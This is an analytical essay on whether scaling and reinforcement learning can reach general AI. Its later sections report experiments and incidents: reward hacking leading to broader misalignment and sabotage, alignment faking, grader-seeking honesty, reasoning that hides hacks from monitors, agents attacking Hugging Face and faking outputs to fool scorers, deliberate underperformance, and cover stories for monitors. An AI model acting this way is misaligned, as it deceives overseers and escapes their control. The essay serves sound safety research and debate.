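Ordinary language models have surprised many people besides Dalrymple. The claim that existing methods cannot reach general AI is a prediction, and by late 2026 there is plenty of data to check it against. The data covers how well models predict text, which developers can measure very precisely, and what models can do, which matters more but is much harder to measure.

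### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models and in 2022 published this formula for predicting a model's loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over text the model has not seen.
- *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
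- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated it at 1.69.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, with *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having too little text, with *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Their own model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with *N* × *D*. Ten times as much therefore pays for about 3.16 times as many weights and 3.16 times as much text:

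| Computing power | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

The first step up in scale adds nine times Chinchilla's training compute, while the last adds 900 times Chinchilla's training compute and yields half as much improvement as the first.

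This argument that scaling must run out is weaker than it looks, because it is about loss, and small changes in loss can go with big changes in ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. These numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.

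A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, this difference makes the right text e^23, or about ten billion, times as likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks performance in practice, given that it doesn't measure success at any task.

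The scaling law cannot predict which ability will arrive at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this for OpenAI's models. The law is therefore poor evidence either that ability has a ceiling or that more scaling will be enough.

### Where the computing power comes from

Developers have kept making progress despite diminishing returns because they have increased computing power exponentially. Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three yearly factors:

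- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- Spending: developers invest about 2.5 times as much.
- Algorithms: better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third, which is like having 3 times as much.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call "effective compute". The first two factors give 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs over the past decade. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also gets 10, by multiplying fourfold growth in computing power by 2.5 for algorithms. Both calculations draw on much the same research, so their agreement is a bit less reassuring than it looks.

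At a growth rate of tenfold a year, developers move down about one row of the Chinchilla table each year. The factor for algorithms is the least certain part of that rate. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of 6, which would raise total growth to 22.5-fold a year.

Spending is the factor most likely to stop growing. Growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years multiplies the budget by about 9,500, and no company or country could keep that up for long. Without it, the other two factors would still give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year if they were unaffected, but the factors aren't independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a new architecture is 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times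 as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some of the gains from algorithms would stop too.

The supply of text is another constraint. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. They think models may make up for the shortage by generating their own data, for example by practising in simulations, but nobody knows how much progress this can support.

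Even if the best models stopped improving, what they can already do would get much cheaper. The cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, according to what Genewein and colleagues consider a cautious estimate. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years.

### The jump in pretraining in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they came out. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

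The multiple depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. But the direction is surprising even at the low end, because steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz points out that its base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. On this account, the slow years were the anomaly, and the sevenfold figure is so large partly because OpenAI had been doing so badly before.

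Anthropic's data fit this fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. So catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's jump, but it doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic sped up as well.

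The measurement is also uncertain, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible.

Abilities do not yet show a break, though one might expect one if pretraining really is improving seven times as fast. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI lists a best score of 147 in April 2025, 155 in December and nearly 159 in March 2026, a rise of a little over a point a month. Techkoll reports that neither this index nor METR's has a break to match the one in the loss.

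METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that this can improve while the loss hardly changes. Kaplan similarly argues that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' abilities but barely changed their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, those with the same pretraining loss still improve about 52% as fast as the best such models do overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. This would mean that about half of progress comes from sources other than pretraining, though the figure may not apply to models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

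The 2026 data are strong evidence against the view, common in 2024 and 2025, that pretraining had stopped yielding much improvement. But they don't show that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast.

### Before and after

Some tests that AI systems nearly all failed in 2025 have since become easy or at least manageable:

| Test | What it measures | Best early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
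| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems with a definite answer | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions across many disciplines | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of paid freelance projects done at least as well as by a professional | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

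QbitAI reported both FrontierMath scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The early scores on the other two tests come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published the recent scores on those two tests in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and all its problems had known solutions. Working mathematicians often don't know whether a problem has a solution or is worth solving. GPT-6 Astra was also tested on a revised version, so its score isn't perfectly comparable with the one from July 2025, but no revision could account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

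Humanity's Last Exam is similarly limited because it measures whether a model can answer hard questions that experts have already answered. The early models also had no tools, so some of the rise in scores may come from later models looking things up.

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of the three to a test of general AI, because the projects are real jobs and people judge the results. Models also do worst on it. Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of a professional on most of the projects, and its nearest rivals in Anthropic's comparison scored only about 21%. Each project also comes as a finished brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, change the plan halfway and deal with the consequences months later.

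The Riemann hypothesis is a different kind of evidence, because nobody knew the answer in advance. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a known estimate. Mathematicians widely considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

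He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day by running the proof through several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). As with Claude's software proofs, people still had to check the theorem itself (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture within a day (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*).

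This proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only recombine what they have read. But Claude didn't work alone. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. There is also no readable version of the proof yet. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

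Mathematics also suits existing methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A model can therefore practise on millions of problems and get a reliable score each time, which most jobs don't allow.

Programming is somewhere in between, because tests catch some mistakes and miss others. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task can take a person before the model's success rate falls to half. The newsletter Understanding AI lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The time horizon therefore grew about 360-fold in under three years.

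Multiplying an AI's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Much of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that range, so it was easier than it looks, while the later jump to three hours was harder.

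A model can also pass a test without doing the job well. METR's *Notes* describe a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Models have improved since then. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

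### What the sceptics predicted

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Richard Sutton are probably the best-known critics of the idea that scaling language models leads to general AI. They disagree on a lot, and their predictions have varied widely in accuracy.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object resting on a table moves with the table when you push it. He thought that no text explains this. His prediction failed about a year later, when ChatGPT could answer a question about what happens to the object.

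LeCun also argued that errors compound, as Wilson had feared for self-improving AI. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step and can't recover, it gets *n* steps right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If the chance of a fatal mistake in the Riemann proof had been only one in a million per line, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have been about one in 24 million. The proof exists because Lean rejects bad steps and the model can try again. So LeCun's conclusion has failed wherever a model can find and correct its mistakes. Models are still weak at long tasks with no checker, and compounding errors may be part of the reason.

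More fundamentally, LeCun argues that a system can't learn how the physical world works mainly from text, which is why he is developing a different architecture. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. None of the results above test his claim. It also matters less for general AI as defined here, which requires mental work but not physical tasks such as clearing a table.

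**Marcus.** In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It wasn't. Two months later he made a more careful set of predictions, and he deserves credit for making them specific enough to check. In an open letter to Elon Musk, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
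- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus said he would lose if AI managed three of the tasks. AI has essentially managed the last one, since Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem covered some of the hardest mathematics. It is not close to managing the cooking task. On the coding task, Genewein and colleagues mention that AI ported Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is far more than the 10,000 lines the task requires, but a port starts from a program that already works, and "bug-free" is a very demanding standard. Whether AI has managed the film and novel tasks depends on how strictly one reads "accurately"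 and "reliably". Marcus could still win in 2029.

His general complaint is that neural networks are unreliable and need help from symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. The first half holds, since chatbots still state falsehoods confidently. In support of the second half, he can fairly point out that Claude needed Lean, which is a symbolic system. But Lean already existed, and a language model learned to use it much as it learned to use a web browser, so combining the two didn't require a new foundation for AI.

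In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how much skill it has, because a developer can produce any amount of skill with enough data. He made a test called ARC, in which each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

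François Chollet thought larger language models alone would not solve ARC, and for five years he was right. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5% on the first version of the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He has since made harder versions, including games in which the player gets no instructions.

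His prediction about pretraining held, but ARC did not keep out everything built on language models. His point about efficiency still stands. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla trained on 14,000 times as many tokens, and newer models use more. A trained model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in a prompt, but only after training on all that text. This inefficiency could rule out general AI under some definitions, but not under the one used here, which counts any system that can do the work, however wastefully it learned.

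Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a famous argument for relying on computing power rather than human knowledge, yet in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he argued that language models are a dead end. He said that they learn to imitate what people say, not to predict the results of their own actions, and that they stop learning once they are in use.

The last part has held up better than anything else on this list. Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning among the clear weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. After a year in a company's accounts department, a person would be much better at the job, but an AI agent would normally have the same weights as on its first day, unless the developer had replaced it with a newer model.

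But the agent can keep notes on the company's suppliers and on its own past mistakes, and read them before each task. Nobody has shown how far notes can replace real learning. They work well for facts ("this supplier sends its invoices twice") and probably much less well for judgement. If good notes turn out to be enough, it won't matter that Sutton was right about how the models work.

Sutton's objection to imitation has held up less well. Models that first learn by imitating people can then surpass them through reinforcement learning, the method he did more than almost anyone to create. He would prefer to leave out the imitation, but so far nobody has achieved nearly as much without it.

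### Was reinforcement learning on reasoning a new paradigm?

Whether the sceptics were right depends partly on how one classifies reasoning models such as o1 and o3. If these models only extend existing methods, people who said that language models could not do what they do were wrong. If the models are a new paradigm, those people can say they were right that AI needed a new idea.

The Epoch index had been rising steadily, and its slope roughly doubled around the time the new models appeared. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on other measures, but not on a set of unusual programming problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Its researchers suggest that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. If so, the gains came largely in areas developers trained for, and were less general than they appear from the main index.

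In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, about twofold, but OpenAI's did so in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Some people credited Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with AI research, but he wonders whether it came from the same change in training, made a year later. If he is right, that change speeds up a company's models only once, and the next speed-up will have to come from something else.

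Reasoning models are an evolution rather than a paradigm shift, by the distinction Genewein and colleagues draw. They are transformers, their training starts with predicting text, and gradient descent adjusts their weights. Developers were already using reinforcement learning on chatbots before ChatGPT. For reasoning models, they used far more of it, scored answers by whether they were correct, and let the models write at length before answering.

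This seems the right way to classify them, but it should make people who trust trend lines a bit uncomfortable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Anyone who had used the Chinchilla formula to forecast those years would have been tracking the wrong quantity. A small design change with a large effect got existing methods past a limit that Chollet had correctly identified.

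Continual learning could also come from extending existing methods. Genewein and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to think that such extensions might be enough for human-level AI. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, consists of a perfect predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. Pretraining on a huge range of text is a rough but practical approximation of the predictor, and reinforcement learning and agent software might supply the planner. They know of no fundamental theoretical obstacle to this approach, though they admit that the argument is incomplete. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and the theory doesn't indicate how much a real system would need.

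## Experiments and incidents that test the safety of existing methods

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. This training also rewards a model for cheating whenever the cheat fools the scoring program. The older arguments about safety depended on what a system learns when its score doesn't reflect what its developers want, and researchers can now create that situation on purpose.

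### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test can run. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training on which those cheats worked.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with people who had malicious plans, and pretending to be aligned. When working on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad bad behaviour.

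The team tried several remedies:

- Closing the loopholes worked. A model that never learned to cheat did not become misaligned in other ways either.
- Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training did better.
- Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

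The usual explanation for the last result is that cheating against its developers' wishes teaches a model that it is the sort of system that does forbidden things, while cheating with permission does not.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect on Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating was the way to pass. Afterwards they measured misalignment with an automated audit and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, it could gain a bigger role at its firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

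Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on the combined measure, where higher scores are worse. With inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting works only while the developer controls the training. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether they could protect a model beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weak spots in their tests. The model's answers then matched the documents on every measure they tried. It described cheating favourably, maintained this view in debates, and approved of its own cheats.

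They then ran the same reinforcement learning, and the model became *more* misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any of the five runs without the documents. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores together, so the chance of this happening by luck is 1/126, or about 0.8%.

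Documents could still steer what the model learned when the idea in them was new to it. Jose and Stastny invented a link between cheating and certain ethical opinions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions. But the documents failed to override the model's existing association between cheating and being bad. This is a problem for checking a model's values by asking about them, because the model gave the right answers and later training still took it in the wrong direction.

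These were short training runs on a model from 2024, so larger models may behave differently. Inoculation prompting also isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which it had no measurable benefit on the models tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. Something similar happened when Anthropic's chat training left the agent misaligned.

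### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, tried to train bad behaviour away directly. Their target was covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule, withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly on a test. They wrote down principles against it and trained two OpenAI models to reason about these principles before acting. Then they compared each model before and after, on 26 tests that differed from the training tasks:

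| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions in unfamiliar situations is about what an engineer would hope for, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. To see whether this mattered, the researchers changed the models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when they were more convinced they were in a test, and more when they were less convinced. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested, and nobody knows how much.

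In July 2026 the same two organisations published a more direct way to study this. A model that keeps its promises in every test might care about honesty, or it might expect honesty to score well. As long as honesty does score well, both kinds of model behave identically, so observing their behaviour can't tell them apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round this by changing what the model believed about its score. They trained two copies of one model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy read the reverse. Both then faced tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an early and a late snapshot of o3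 from its reinforcement learning:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was honest mainly when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so the 9% alone makes it look more honest than it was. This dependence on reward grew during training. A similar trend appeared across 14 sets of coding tasks when the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or developers. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, so the model had not simply become more responsive to instructions in general.

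Højmark and colleagues used snapshots that had no safety training, so their results show how reinforcement learning for ability can change a model before safety training starts, not how the o3 that customers used behaved. Training a different OpenAI model to cheat on tests had an even clearer effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

More safety training may not fix a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants, because the model will get full marks and training will have nothing to correct. Apollo found related reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasons, unprompted, that a bad action now could become more likely later if training reinforces it. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to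 be protecting goals that its developers would want. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported in 2026 that the model also behaved better on several other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on a small open model, which also became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. Results on two other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. If good traits spread beyond the situations used in training, as bad ones do, developers do not have to anticipate every case.

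### Google's accidental experiment

Many developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works only if the reasoning stays candid, and Google discovered by accident that training can make it less so. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of solutions that usually indicate a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

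Suppose a batch of answers contained 100 hacks at the start of the run, about 11 of them silent. If hacks increased in line with their warning signs, the same batch would contain 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

Google also had something close to a control, a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. There was only one small run of each kind, but the result is what one would predict, because the penalty discouraged the model from writing about a hack, and leaving out the words was easier than giving up the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not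 penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding the penalty doesn't guarantee candid reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet.

### The Hugging Face incident

Laboratory experiments don't show whether models behave like this when nobody is trying to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 ended up sharing an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

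Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents given impossible tasks therefore looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

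They mistakenly thought that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have received full marks within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out by improper means.

Many agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group and because they were inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This behaviour doesn't fit a model that cares only about its own score. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so a useful habit may have carried over to a situation where it was harmful, though the investigators could not check this.

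At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked output. The faked outputs the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Where agents explained their tampering, they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but people also rely on those records to find out what an agent did.

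An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for about 95% of the activity. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with some of its cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test, so the incident was not limited to one experimental model.

OpenAI confined the investigation to seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model, and there were so many transcripts that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse them. Its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view. OpenAI has separately said that agents had used such message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after the period under investigation.

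Other companies have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that agents escaped their test environments at both Anthropic and Meta. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

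Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this is what one should expect from training that rewards success and punishes only the violations that a monitor catches. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Success earns 1 point. An agent that obeys the rules succeeds 20% of the time, and one that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time. A monitor catches 10% of violations, and each one it catches costs 5 points:

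- Obeying earns 0.2 points on average.
- Breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points.

Breaking the rules earns more reward than obeying them, so training makes it more common. If developers improve the monitor until it catches 20% of violations, breaking the rules earns 0.9 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.1, which is less than obeying earns. But if the agent then learns to avoid detection half the time, the catch rate falls back to 10%. On an impossible task, obeying earns nothing, so breaking the rules earns more unless the monitor catches at least 18% of violations.

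Baum adds that separate safety training might not help, because an agent that can tell it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training. Baum's argument about incentives explains why an agent could describe a rule correctly and still break it, but it doesn't establish how often real training rewards violations. Developers can also weaken the incentive to break rules by removing impossible tasks or by giving credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible.

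### The strongest models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. Højmark and colleagues recount an episode from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work accordingly.

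Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon found that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

The weight a clean result deserves depends on the quality of the audit. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, note that automated auditors often produce unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train better auditors. In their first attempts, the auditors also learned to hack the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. A scoring rule that compared pairs of investigations fixed most of this. Trained with that rule, a small Claude model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude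 Opus 4.6, and almost never raised false alarms.

By August 2026, test results were affecting release plans. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In the same report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but was using heavily for its own coding and data generation (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse by outsiders, but it does much less to prevent incidents like OpenAI's in July, which started with an internal model.

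*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

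OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. It said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining one recent model to improve security.

The two dozen anonymous sources are a small part of the two companies' staff, and their accounts are weaker evidence than a published experiment. But they have seen models that outsiders can't test, and their accounts closely resemble what Google measured. Hubinger, who called most current models "pretty well aligned" in 2025, wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

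### Ordinary engineering or a change of surface

One can read this record as ordinary engineering, in which developers find a failure, measure it, trace its cause and reduce it, much as aircraft makers learned from crashes. Anthropic traced much of Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to a dataset. OpenAI and Apollo cut covert actions thirtyfold, and Google noticed its own mistake and published the numbers. Closing a loophole in a coding task does not require a new foundation for AI.

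Opponents argue that these fixes change what people can see without showing what the model has learned. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and thinks nobody can yet align AI reliably. He says current methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". The evolution analogy gives reason to expect this, as do the silent hacks in Google's run and the model that approved of cheating but still became more misaligned.

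Neither view explains all the results. Inoculation prompting is hard for the pessimists to explain, because it improved what the model learned from cheating while leaving the visible cheating almost unchanged. This suggests that training can change more than visible behaviour. The optimists have the harder problem, though, because they need to know which remedies do this. Passing behavioural tests is not enough to show it, since Jose and Stastny's documents passed every one before they failed.

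Several observations would help to decide between the two views.

Researchers could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues, which changes a model's beliefs about its score, before and after the model's safety training. If the training instils honesty, the 78-point gap should shrink towards zero. If it only teaches the model what graders like, the model should behave better in ordinary tests while the gap stays wide. The test may eventually stop working, since GPT-5.5 already recognised a simpler version that put the grader's preference in the prompt.

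If a model really holds a goal, the goal should survive further reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny cite work in which the effects of early alignment training often did not survive later training. If the effects of newer methods last through long training that sometimes rewards cheating, that would be good evidence for the engineering view.

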